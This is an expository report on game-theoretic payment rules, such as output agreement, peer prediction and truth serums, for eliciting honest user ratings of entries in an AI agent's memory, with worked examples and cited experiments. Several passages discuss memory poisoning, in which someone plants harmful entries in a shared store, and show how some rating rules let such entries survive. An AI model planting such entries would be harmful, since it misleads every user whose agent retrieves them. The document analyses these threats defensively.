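# Incentive-compatible user ratings for deciding what an AI agent remembers

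## How an agent's memory works and where user ratings enter

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step. It searches documents, runs code or calls other software, then reads the results and chooses what to do next. The model usually stays the same from one task to the next, so an agent that solves a difficult problem on Monday would have to solve it again from scratch on Tuesday. To avoid this, developers attach a memory, a database outside the model that holds records of earlier work. Each record, called a memory entry, may hold a past task with its solution, a fact, or a lesson such as "start the database before running these tests".

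Some memory entries are wrong, and others have become outdated. Every system with a memory therefore needs a memory gate, a rule for deciding whether to store an entry, keep it, rank it higher or delete it. User ratings are an easy-to-collect source of information for the gate. After a task, a user can rate the entry the agent relied on as helpful or unhelpful. But users may click without looking, rate for personal gain, or want a harmful entry stored. Game theorists have designed payment rules for the similar problem of getting truthful reports from people when nobody has the right answer to check them against. The question is whether such rules can keep ratings of memory entries honest, and for which kinds of users they fail.

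### The memory cycle

When a task arrives, the system looks for entries from similar tasks. Typically, an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system picks the few entries whose lists are closest to the new task's. It puts those entries into the model's prompt as worked examples. The agent then does the task, which produces a new pair consisting of the task and what the agent did. The gate stores or discards that pair, and from time to time it also reviews old entries and deletes some.

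Ratings can enter this cycle at two points. Somebody can judge whether the agent's work is good enough to store as an example, or whether a stored entry helped with a later task after the agent retrieved it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, and their results are the clearest measurement of how much the quality of the judgement matters.

The experiments used three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It was given 2,392 tasks, started with 100 entries in memory and retrieved four per task. AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It was given 2,000 driving scenes, started with 180 entries and retrieved one at a time. A prediction counted as a success if its average distance from the true path was below a set limit. CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack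 from features of network traffic. It was given 1,200 cases, started with 100 entries and retrieved three per case. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model.

Each agent ran under four rules for adding entries to its memory. The first left the initial memory unchanged, and the second stored everything. The third stored whatever an automatic judge approved. For AgentDriver and CIC-IoT Agent, the judge was a language model that answered yes or no, while EHRAgent relied only on the model's own signal that the task was finished. The fourth stored only work that passed a strict evaluation.

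| Rule for adding entries | EHRAgent, accuracy (%) | AgentDriver, success (%) | CIC-IoT Agent, accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Automatic judge | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict evaluation | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was the worst rule for all three agents, though the differences were small for CIC-IoT Agent. Compared with a fixed memory, the automatic judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but made AgentDriver perform worse. Strict evaluation worked best for all three agents, and it left EHRAgent with 1,012 entries, compared with 2,411 when it stored everything.

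Xiong and colleagues call the strict rule "human evaluation", but they simulated the human by comparing the agent's output with the known correct answer. The bottom row therefore shows how much correct ratings help, not how much real users' ratings would. Results with real users could fall anywhere between that row and the "add everything" row, or be worse than "add everything" if the raters are hostile.

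### Why one bad entry spreads

The gate matters so much because agents copy what they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues measured how closely each task resembled the task in the retrieved entry, and how closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs were. The researchers call this the experience-following property, and they found it again with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It is roughly what one would expect from a model that learns from examples in its prompt, since a closer example is a stronger reason to do the same again. A growing memory strengthens the effect, because a larger store is more likely to contain a close match.

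Copying helps when the entry is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the gate may store the result as a second entry that can spread it. To isolate this effect, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver under each rule with the same retrieved examples, but replaced whatever the agent had stored with the true path. The agent using its own stored errors immediately did worse than the one using error-free examples. The gap kept widening under "add everything" and under the automatic judge. Under strict evaluation it closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than with the error-free examples. In another run, they added random noise to the starting entries and kept the memory fixed, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

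Their deletion experiments come closest to a user rating an entry after using it. In what they call history-based deletion, the gate keeps a running average of how well tasks went when the agent had retrieved a given entry. Once the agent has retrieved the entry about five times, the gate deletes it if the average is too low. With scores from strict evaluation, this raised EHRAgent from 38.9 to 42.7 percent, CIC-IoT Agent from 63.3 to 67.7 percent, and AgentDriver by about one point. Some of the deleted entries came from tasks that looked similar to later ones but gave the agent little it could use, a fault that no check at the time of storage would reveal.

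When the automatic judge supplied the scores, the same deletion rule lowered AgentDriver from 37.0 to 34.0 and CIC-IoT Agent from 60.7 to 53.1, well below what a frozen memory achieved, though EHRAgent gained slightly. So a gate that acts on unreliable ratings can be worse than no gate. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and I expect the sizes of these effects to differ in current agents, but the dependence on the rater is hard to dismiss.

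### Private and shared memory

With a private memory, the agent retrieves entries from a user's sessions only in that user's later sessions. The user can rate these entries and has a good reason to rate them honestly, because a bad entry wastes only their own time. But each entry has only one rater, so a payment rule that compares different people's ratings won't work.

A shared memory reuses entries written during one user's session in other users' sessions. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a pool of lessons from other users in addition to lessons from the current user. On Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, the pool raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. On VitaBench 2.0, a test of personalised services such as food delivery, it raised average task success by about 1.8 points. Sharing helped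 most when a user's own history contained little relevant information. However, the VitaBench pool included lessons only from tasks that the benchmark had scored as complete successes, so the lessons were selected using the true outcomes.

Sharing memory also works between different models. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a shared memory from their firm, The Memory Company. On simulated bank-customer requests, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without memory and in 28.9 percent when it could read a memory store built by the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

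A bad entry in a private store misleads one person, but in a shared store it misleads everyone whose task resembles it. In Hu and colleagues' system, agents can retrieve five lessons per task, private and shared combined, so a useless shared lesson can also push out a good private one. Sharing also exposes agents to memory poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants a harmful or false entry.

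How much this matters depends on who else is writing and rating. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) distinguishes the memory of an individual agent, an organisation and an open community by how much contributors trust each other. Colleagues at one firm are identifiable, answer to managers and share an interest in the store. In an open community, the gate has to weigh observations from unknown raters.

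Sharing also makes ratings harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues give the example of a memory entry that combines a coding procedure suited to every employee with a naming convention that suits only its author. A user who dislikes the convention may honestly rate the entry unhelpful even though the procedure is sound. Their design keeps preferences in each user's private store and shares only the procedures, which should make ratings of shared entries easier to interpret.

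### Systems that already collect ratings

Several memory products accept ratings. Mem0's *feedback mechanism* lets an application mark a memory as positive, negative or very negative. MemOS's *Add Feedback* updates the memory in response to a user's written complaint. But people see the agent's answer and rarely the memories behind it. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that users and developers lack tools for tracing which memories the agent retrieved and how they shaped the output. Papr, another memory service, handles this by storing a user's score for an answer together with the identifiers of the memories that the answer cited. However, when an answer draws on one good memory and one bad one, both get the same score.

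Pankaj (2026), in *User Signal Die at the Retrieval Boundary*, describes Reflect, a system that ranks memories by their similarity to the task and by how past runs that used them turned out. Reflect ranks by similarity alone until enough reviews accumulate, and Pankaj acknowledges that noisy reviews produce a noisy ranking.

Among shared stores for coding agents, the best documented is one at the software company SAP. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, report that by 22 July 2026 it had processed 900 contributions from selected internal teams and turned them into 1,144 entries. Agents and people can both vote, through separate channels, with one vote per identity, entry and channel. The votes feed a trust score from 0 to 10, which also reflects whether the entry has examples and caveats and how recent it is. The part that depends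 on votes is

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where v is the number of votes, R the share of them that are positive, C the score the system assumes before any votes, and m the number of votes that this assumption counts for. With few votes B stays near C, and with many it approaches R. The formula stops two early votes from making or breaking an entry. It also means that a wrong but unsuspicious entry goes on reaching agents until enough negative votes arrive, which Dhanyamraju and Raghav list among the system's limitations. They have not yet checked the score against success on actual tasks.

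In Spark, the agent itself reports whether a retrieved entry was useful, and those reports are used in a trust estimate that affects ranking. Tablan and colleagues did not test how well this works when feedback is wrong. They used a benchmark that judged every episode correctly and left noisy feedback out of the paper's scope.

The third store is cq, an open-source project of Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla. According to the documentation's *Introduction*, an agent can confirm an entry that proved correct or flag one as wrong or stale. In the design described in *Architecture*, an entry starts with a confidence of 0.5, and confirmations from three agents at three independent organisations outweigh 800 from two organisations. A human reviewer must approve an entry before it moves from one agent's private store to an organisation's. There is also a public tier, but when the hosted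 service launched, only Mozilla.ai staff could add entries to it (*cq exchange*). By contrast, *Shared Memory Quality* (Wright, 2026) describes a pool whose entries every agent reads as authoritative and no agent can flag.

The papers on SAP's store and on Spark describe no reward for raters. Both systems get ratings by telling the agent to provide them. SAP's uses configuration files that encourage voting, and Spark's test setup prompts the agent after each task. SAP's designers rule out one obvious incentive by insisting that nobody use feedback histories to assess employees' performance. The closest thing to a reward is in the draft proposal for cq, *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), which suggests that reviewers earn reputation and wider privileges, and lose them if other users often flag the entries they approved. For ordinary confirmations, the reputation goes to the entry's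 author, not to the agent that confirmed it.

Wilson also discusses asking contributors for a deposit that they forfeit if an entry turns out badly, but warns of a "pay to pollute" problem, in which a rich company could accept the losses to fill the store with advice to use its own product. The proposal also explains why user ratings are worth having even where trusted reviewers exist. A reviewer can judge whether an entry looks right but cannot reproduce the conditions in which an agent tried it, and the users who tried it have that information.

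### Four kinds of rater

In game theory, a rater's signal is what the rater privately observed, in this case whether the entry helped, and the report is what the rater tells the system. Nobody else sees the signal, so a false report looks the same as a true one. The prior is what people believe about an entry's quality before anyone has used the entry.

An honest rater uses the entry and reports the signal. A lazy rater presses whichever button is convenient without observing the signal, so the report carries no information about the entry. A strategic rater reports whatever earns the most under the payment rule, whether or not it is true. An adversarial rater, such as Wilson's company that can afford to lose money, wants a particular entry kept or removed and ignores the payment rule. When the rater is an agent, these labels apply to whoever controls its instructions.

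Someone who is lazy when ratings are unpaid may become strategic when they are paid, and a well-designed payment would then make it worthwhile to look at the entry and report what happened. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a strategic rater can do no better than report honestly when the other raters are honest.

That last condition refers to an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no one gains by deviating alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because if everyone else does it, you should too. Driving on the left is another, and both satisfy the definition equally well. Raters know only their own signal when they choose, so they compare strategies by the payment they expect on average, given their beliefs about what others saw. This kind of equilibrium is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

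### A worked example

Suppose users rate an entry in a shared memory as "helpful" or "unhelpful". The entry is either sound or bad, with a prior probability of 0.8 that it is sound. Users find a sound entry helpful 90 percent of the time; otherwise it does not fit their task, or something else goes wrong. They find a bad entry helpful 15 percent of the time, perhaps because the agent ignored it and succeeded anyway. Given the entry's quality, users' experiences are independent.

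Before anyone has used the entry, the chance that a given user will find it helpful is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. A user who finds it helpful should then put the probability that it is sound at 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96, and a user who finds it unhelpful should put it at 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32.

Each user can also use these beliefs to predict another user's experience. After a helpful experience, the probability that another user finds the entry helpful is 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.87. After an unhelpful one it is 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.15 = 0.39, so even a disappointed user should think it fairly likely that the next person will be satisfied. The two probabilities differ because both users' experiences depend on the same hidden fact. Without this difference, comparing raters would provide no information for a payment rule to use.

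A bad entry might also survive for some time under a formula like SAP's. With C = 0.75 and m = 10, if users vote honestly and 15 percent of the votes on the entry are positive, B falls below one half at the eighth vote. If only one user in ten votes, about eighty people will have received the entry by then.

A simpler gate could collect three ratings per entry and keep the entry if at least two are "helpful". With three honest raters, it would keep 97 percent of the sound entries and 6 percent of the bad ones, reducing the share of bad entries in the store from 20 percent to about 1.5 percent. If one of the three were a lazy rater who always presses "helpful", the gate would keep 28 percent of the bad entries, which would then make up 6.5 percent of the store. With two such raters, every entry would pass, and the share of bad entries would stay at 20 percent.

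## Paying raters for agreeing with one another

The simplest way to pay for ratings that nobody can check is to reward agreement. The system picks two users who relied on the same memory entry, hides each user's rating from the other, and pays both if the ratings match. Game theorists call this rule output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two strangers scored points by typing the same label for a picture.

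In the worked example, 80 percent of entries are sound. Suppose a match pays $1 and the other rater, the peer, reports honestly. A user whom the entry helped expects the peer to say "helpful" with probability 0.87, so saying "helpful" earns 87 cents on average and saying "unhelpful" earns 13. A user whom the entry did not help expects the peer to say "helpful" with probability 0.39, so the honest report, "unhelpful", earns 61 cents on average and the false one earns 39.

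In both cases, a rater expects to earn more by reporting honestly. The honesty margin is the expected payment a rater loses by misreporting once while everyone else is honest. It is 74 cents for the satisfied user but only 22 cents for the disappointed one, whose report matters most to the gate's decision.

### When bad entries are rare

Suppose that 95 percent of the entries are sound. Users are disappointed 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 13.75 percent of the time, mostly by sound entries that did not fit the task. A disappointed user should therefore put the probability that the entry is sound at 0.095 / 0.1375 = 0.69. The probability that an honest peer says "helpful" is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.15 = 0.67. Reporting the failure earns 33 cents on average, and hiding it earns 67. Strategic raters will therefore say "helpful" whatever happened, so the gate will get no warning from them.

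The incentive flips at the point where a disappointed user thinks the peer equally likely to say either thing. If q is the probability, after the disappointment, that the entry is sound, this means

0.9q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.5

which gives q = 0.467, or odds of 0.875 to 1. A disappointing experience is 8.5 times as likely with a bad entry as with a sound one (0.85 against 0.10), so it divides the odds that the entry is sound by 8.5. Before the experience, the odds must have been 0.875 × 8.5 = 7.44 to 1, which is a probability of 88 percent. If more than about 88 percent of entries are sound, output agreement pays disappointed users to keep quiet. (At the other extreme, if fewer than 13 percent are sound, it pays satisfied users to hide their success.)

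A well-run memory will be above that threshold. In the earlier example, a gate with three honest ratings per entry cut the share of bad entries to 1.5 percent. If the operator then used output agreement to pay for ratings of the surviving entries, a disappointed user would expect "helpful" from a peer with probability 0.81, and so would earn more by also answering "helpful". The better the gate works, the less this payment encourages the honest ratings the gate depends on. The payment will probably fail to expose poisoned entries for the same reason. An attacker who plants ten harmful entries among 2,000 sound ones barely changes the share of sound entries, so a user who gets a harmful one earns most by assuming bad luck and rating it "helpful".

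The threshold also depends on the error rates. If sound entries disappointed one user in a hundred instead of one in ten, a failure would be much stronger evidence of a bad entry, and the threshold would rise to 98 percent. But if bad entries help more than half of their users, there is no safe range, because a disappointed user always expects the next person to be satisfied. A poisoned entry that does harm only on certain tasks could easily help more than half of its users.

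In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) give the general condition for output agreement to be truthful, which is that signals are "self-dominating". This means that whatever a rater observed is also what a peer most probably observed. They regard this as a strong assumption, and without it raters over-report the majority signal.

### Experiences that come in degrees

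So far we have assumed that each experience is either good or bad. In practice, an entry might save a user an hour, a minute or nothing, and the user has to decide how much help counts as "helpful". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that this choice is enough to make output agreement fail, even under conditions where it would work if experiences were only good or bad.

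In the running example, each rater's experience is a number, the sum of a quality shared by all raters and the rater's own noise. Both parts follow a bell curve centred on zero. The operator announces a cutoff and asks raters to report "high" above it and "low" below it. Suppose the cutoff is 0.1 and a rater's experience was 0.11. The rater expects the peer's experience to be closer to the average of zero, and so gives only a 48 percent chance that the peer will say "high". Reporting "low" therefore pays better. Once raters just above the cutoff report "low", the effective cutoff rises to, say, 0.13, and the same reasoning applies to the raters just above that. It keeps rising until everyone reports "low" regardless of experience. If the cutoff starts below zero, it falls until everyone reports "high". Only a cutoff of exactly zero stays in place, and any small error will start it moving.

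If three quarters of experiences with memory entries count as "helpful", the cutoff is below the average experience. One theoretical model predicts that ratings would then drift towards "helpful" for everything. The model assumes that raters notice small differences in expected payment, so I would expect the drift to be slow where payments are a few cents.

### What agreement can bring out

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) argue that output agreement obtains common knowledge rather than everything raters know. Common knowledge is what all raters know, know that the others know, and so on without end. They prove that for any question and any pattern of information among the raters, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives the best answer based on common knowledge, and anyone who deviates earns strictly less. For example, a rater who recognises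 a woodcock in a picture may type "bird", because the other rater may not know what a woodcock is.

In the running example, no user's experience is common knowledge. The raters share only the prior, so in the equilibrium that Waggoner and Chen guarantee, everybody calls every entry helpful. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium when 80 percent of entries are sound, but that depends on the example's particular numbers.

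Raters can even agree on an answer that both know to be wrong. Waggoner and Chen construct a case with three possible situations, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is A in the first and B in the other two. Player 1 can tell whether it is the first situation and therefore always knows the answer. Player 2 can tell only whether it is the third.

If the situation is not the third, Player 2 thinks A is slightly more likely and says A. Even when Player 1 is sure that the answer is B, Player 1 sees a 58 percent chance that Player 2 thinks A is more likely, so Player 1 says A too. Since Player 1 now always says A, Player 2's best reply is always to say A. In the third situation, both players say A even though both know that the answer is B.

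For a shared memory, this suggests that paying raters for agreement suits failures that everybody sees, such as a stored command that no longer exists, but not an entry whose code works and also sends data to a stranger. The one user who reads the code closely will expect others to have missed the problem, and will earn more by rating the entry "helpful".

Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can be guaranteed to elicit more than common knowledge without some assumption about what raters know. An operator who wants raters to report private experiences therefore has to supply some of that knowledge. The proof imagines one rater who can distinguish two situations that look identical to everyone else. The others behave the same way in both situations, so each possible report earns that rater the same expected payment in both. No rule can then make one report strictly best in the first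 situation and a different one strictly best in the second.

### Scoring a rating as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed how to use such knowledge. Their peer prediction method, which gave the family of rules its name, treats each rating as a forecast of another rater's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. In their example, a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so paying for agreement would suppress the complaint.

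The method uses a proper scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters based on the probability they stated and what then happened. Under a proper rule, forecasters maximize their expected payment by stating their true belief. If every other statement has a lower expected payment, the rule is strictly proper. Simply paying forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome is not proper, because someone who believes rain has a 70 percent chance would expect to earn the most by announcing 100 percent.

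A formula that works is the quadratic rule. In the version that Witkowski and Parkes (2011), in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, use, a forecaster who states probability p receives 2p − p² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected payment is

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(1 − p²) = 1 − q + q² − (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Stating anything else costs the square of the difference.

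Raters only press a button, and the operator converts their answer into a forecast, so they don't have to state any probabilities. When 80 percent of entries are sound, "helpful" becomes a forecast of 0.87 that the peer will say "helpful", and "unhelpful" becomes a forecast of 0.39 for the same event. A disappointed user believes the probability is 0.39, so pressing "helpful" would enter a forecast that is off by 0.48 and lose the user 0.48² = 0.23 on average. A satisfied user who presses "unhelpful" loses the same amount.

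With 95 percent sound entries, the two forecasts become 0.89 and 0.67. A user who presses "unhelpful" now earns 0.89 if the peer says "helpful" and only 0.55 if the peer also says "unhelpful", because the forecast attached to "unhelpful" was that the peer would probably say "helpful". On average, the disappointed user earns 0.78 by telling the truth and 0.73 by hiding the failure. The method still works where output agreement fails, but the advantage of telling the truth falls from 0.23 to 0.05.

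The argument that honesty is an equilibrium follows the same steps. If the peer reports honestly, the peer's report equals the peer's signal, and the rater's own signal determines what the rater believes about that report. Pressing a button submits one possible belief for scoring, and the honest button submits the belief the rater actually holds. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the rater expects to earn less from any other button. The same is true for the peer, so neither gains by deviating alone.

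Miller and colleagues also work through a case in which half of all products are good, and good products satisfy 85 percent of buyers while bad ones satisfy 45 percent. A disappointed buyer expects the next one to be satisfied with probability 0.54, so output agreement fails even when good and bad products are equally common. Miller and colleagues instead use a logarithmic scoring rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. On average, the disappointed buyer scores −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one. Adding a constant to every payment makes the payments positive without changing the incentive.

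The argument works only if different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Zhang and Chen (2014) prove in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that no payment rule can strictly reward honest reports of signals without some version of this condition, even if the operator knows everything about the raters' beliefs.

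Experiences that come in degrees are less of a problem here, though the operator loses some control over the rating standard. When items are either good or bad, Miller and colleagues can choose a cutoff and payments that make honest use of two buttons an equilibrium. Their cutoff is the point where a rater thinks the item is equally likely to be good or bad, so the operator cannot simply announce a stricter one.

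### The 2.62 and 1.54 payments

Users might find it strange to earn more when a peer contradicts them. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) describes a rule that looks much more like output agreement. The rule pays only for matches, and pays more for a match on the report that raters expect less often. This report's worked example takes its probabilities from the paper's plumber example. Two matching reports of "unhelpful" earn each rater $2.62, two of "helpful" earn each $1.54, and a mismatch earns nothing.

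A satisfied user who tells the truth expects 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34, and one who lies expects 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34. A disappointed user expects 0.61 × 2.62 = $1.60 from the truth and 0.39 × 1.54 = $0.60 from a lie. The honesty margin is $1 in both cases. Jurca and Faltings chose the payments to produce exactly this result. If x is the payment for matching on "unhelpful" and y the payment for matching on "helpful", they solve

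0.87y − 0.13x = 1 and 0.61x − 0.39y = 1

The answer is x = 2.625 and y = 1.542. No other rule that compares two reports and never charges the rater guarantees a $1 margin at a lower average cost.

Plain output agreement can fail because it pays the same for either match. Any rule that pays for matches has a switch point, which is the probability that the peer says "helpful" above which a rater does best to say it too. Raters do best to be honest if the switch point lies between the two beliefs they can hold. With equal payments it is always 0.5, which is between the original example's beliefs of 0.39 and 0.87. But it is below both 0.67 and 0.89, so raters with either of those beliefs do best to say "helpful". The payments of 2.62 and 1.54 move the switch point to 0.63, halfway between the beliefs in the original example.

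By solving the same two equations for other shares of sound entries, an operator can keep the margin at $1, at a price:

| Share of sound entries | Chance that a peer says "helpful", after a good experience | The same, after a bad experience | Payment for matching on "helpful" | Payment for matching on "unhelpful" | Average payment per honest rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.87 | 0.39 | $1.54 | $2.62 | $1.41 |
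| 95% | 0.89 | 0.67 | $1.95 | $6.93 | $1.82 |
| 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 | $3.42 | $20.37 | $3.15 |

The average cost rises moderately, but the payment for matching on "unhelpful" grows nearly eightfold. Large, unlikely payments are a problem if raters dislike risk. In the last row, a disappointed user has a 19 percent chance of winning $20.37 by telling the truth and an 81 percent chance of winning $3.42 by lying. Telling the truth pays about $1 more on average, but many people would take the safer option. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory this removes the effect of risk aversion. In the experiments they cite, it helped but worked imperfectly.

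A margin of $1 also gives a lazy rater little reason to check entries. In the original example, someone who always presses "helpful" without checking earns 0.75 × 1.54 = $1.16 on average, against $1.41 for an honest rater. Checking changes the report only in the 25 percent of cases where the entry was unhelpful, so it adds an average of 25 cents. A user who values the effort of checking at more than that does better by always pressing "helpful". When 95 percent of entries are sound, checking adds only 14 cents. Miller and colleagues prove that the operator can make checking worthwhile by multiplying all payments by a large enough number, but the bill grows in proportion.

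Honest rating is only one equilibrium under these payments. If everyone always pressed "unhelpful", for example, each rater would earn $2.62 per rating, more than honest raters do.

### What the operator has to know

The operator needs the two beliefs, 0.87 and 0.39, to set the payments. These depend on the share of entries that are sound and on how often sound and bad entries help their users. Could the operator of an agent's memory know these numbers?

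It does not need them exactly. With payments of 2.62 and 1.54, raters earn more by being honest as long as the switch point of 0.63 lies between their beliefs. If the error rates are right, this holds for any share of sound entries from 23 to 94 percent, though the margin shrinks towards the ends of that range. A disappointed user loses only 39 cents by lying when 90 percent of entries are sound, and gains 16 cents when 95 percent are. So an operator that designed its payments for a mediocre store and then cleaned it up would have to recalculate them.

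Miller and colleagues propose estimating the numbers from past ratings. The operator could sort old entries by their percentage of positive ratings and count how many fall into each group. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular, because if people rated honestly before the payments existed, the payments are unnecessary, and if they did not, the operator cannot learn the true numbers from their ratings. Witkowski and Parkes knew of no real system that used peer prediction, and suspected that these knowledge requirements were the reason.

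The objection is strong when ratings are the only source of information, but a memory operator may have other sources. Xiong and colleagues scored their agents' work against known answers, and an operator could run stored entries on similar test tasks or have trusted reviewers examine a sample. If 95 percent of entries are sound, checking 200 at random would estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Payments designed for a 95 percent share still work when the true share is as high as about 98 percent, so 200 entries are barely enough. Measuring how often bad entries help users would take longer, because the sample would contain only about ten of them.

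Another possibility is to start with a rough estimate of the prior and improve it. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) proposes a rule that does this over many rounds and is designed to keep its incentives while the estimate is still inaccurate. This can work in principle because the payments can still work when the estimate is somewhat wrong, as in the range from 23 to 94 percent above.

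The right payments also change with what users can see about an entry. If the next user sees three "helpful" votes and believes them, the probability that the entry is sound is 99.9 percent. A bad experience then lowers the user's estimate of the chance that the next person will vote "helpful" only from 0.900 to 0.893. To keep the honesty margin at $1, the operator would have to pay about $250 for a match on "unhelpful". The operator should therefore hide vote counts from people who have not yet rated. Miller and colleagues suggest something close to this, collecting ratings in small groups and revealing them only once everyone in the group has reported.

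Raters report based on their own beliefs, which can also differ from the operator's estimate. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, point out that two people who both think a restaurant deserves four stars may expect very different ratings from others, for example because one knows that they are picky. When a coding tip fails, a beginner may blame their own inexperience and expect others to succeed, while an expert may conclude that the tip is wrong. Miller and colleagues suggest that the operator model types of rater from their rating histories, as recommender systems do. A large pool of raters also helps. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when raters' priors differ, provided that the pool is large enough and the priors all come from the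 same distribution.

Even an accurate estimate of the prior does not help when a user notices that an entry sends data to a stranger. The user knows that the entry is harmful but that most people will find it helpful, so peer prediction pays the most for rating it "helpful". Miller and colleagues recommend asking separate questions when raters know things that the rating leaves out. An operator could ask "Did the entry help?" and "Did you notice anything unsafe?" and pay for each answer separately. But payments for the second question can reward honesty only if some other raters also notice the problem.

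## Truth serums, which ask raters to predict the other ratings

Peer prediction requires the operator to know how satisfied and disappointed users each expect the next person to rate. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed getting that knowledge from the raters. In his Bayesian truth serum, each rater gives a rating and predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The raters must still share a prior, but the operator no longer has to know it.

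In the examples so far, bad entries failed most of their users. Suppose instead that a bad entry fails only 30 percent of its users, a sound one fails 5 percent, and 95 percent of entries are sound. Overall, users are disappointed 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 6.25 percent of the time. A disappointed user should give the entry a 0.015 / 0.0625 = 0.24 chance of being bad, and should expect 0.24 × 30 + 0.76 × 5 = 11 percent of other users to be disappointed. A satisfied user should give it about a 0.04 chance of being bad and expect 5.9 percent of other users to be disappointed.

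### The two parts of the score

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, set out Prelec's formula. In a large group, a rater receives, for the rating,

ln(actual share of raters who gave that answer / average forecast of that share)

and for the forecast, added up over the two answers,

actual share × ln(the rater's own forecast / actual share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n forecasts. The forecast part is a proper scoring rule that gives zero for a perfect forecast and a negative score for any other.

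The rating part is positive when an answer is more common than raters predicted. This favours honesty because each user's own experience is evidence about everyone else's. A disappointed user expects 11 percent of users to be disappointed, but expects the others to predict only about 6.5 percent on average, because most of them were probably satisfied and will predict a lower share. "Unhelpful" therefore looks to that user like the answer that raters are underestimating.

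If the entry is bad, "unhelpful" scores 1.44 and "helpful" scores −0.28. If it is sound, they score −0.20 and 0.01. A disappointed user, who thinks there is a 24 percent chance that the entry is bad, expects to score 0.19 by answering honestly and −0.06 by lying. A satisfied user expects 0.002 for honesty and −0.14 for lying. Under output agreement, the disappointed user would have expected a higher score for saying "helpful". As with the earlier rules, honesty is only one of the equilibria.

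### Letting the surprising answer win

The gate can use the same comparison to decide whether to keep the entry. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, which is wrong, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no expected to be outnumbered. So "no" got more votes than people predicted on average, and the rule picked it.

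A majority vote admits the bad memory entry, because 70 percent of its users find it helpful. The average forecast of "unhelpful" ratings is 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 5.9 = 7.5 percent, and the actual share is 30 percent. "Unhelpful" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the gate rejects the entry. For a sound entry, the average forecast is 6.2 percent and the actual share is 5 percent, so the gate admits it. The rule works because users don't know which kind of entry they have, so their forecasts fall between the two possible shares, 5 and 30 percent.

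Asking users how sure they are could not replace asking them to predict the other ratings. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions, one whose right answer is "yes" and one whose right answer is "no", for which ideal raters' votes and confidence are the same and only their forecasts of the other votes differ.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the most like rating a memory with few bad entries, because expensive works are also rare. Professionals knew this, so they tended to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional had already allowed for the rarity, so the majority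 vote counted it many times. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50 to about 25 percent.

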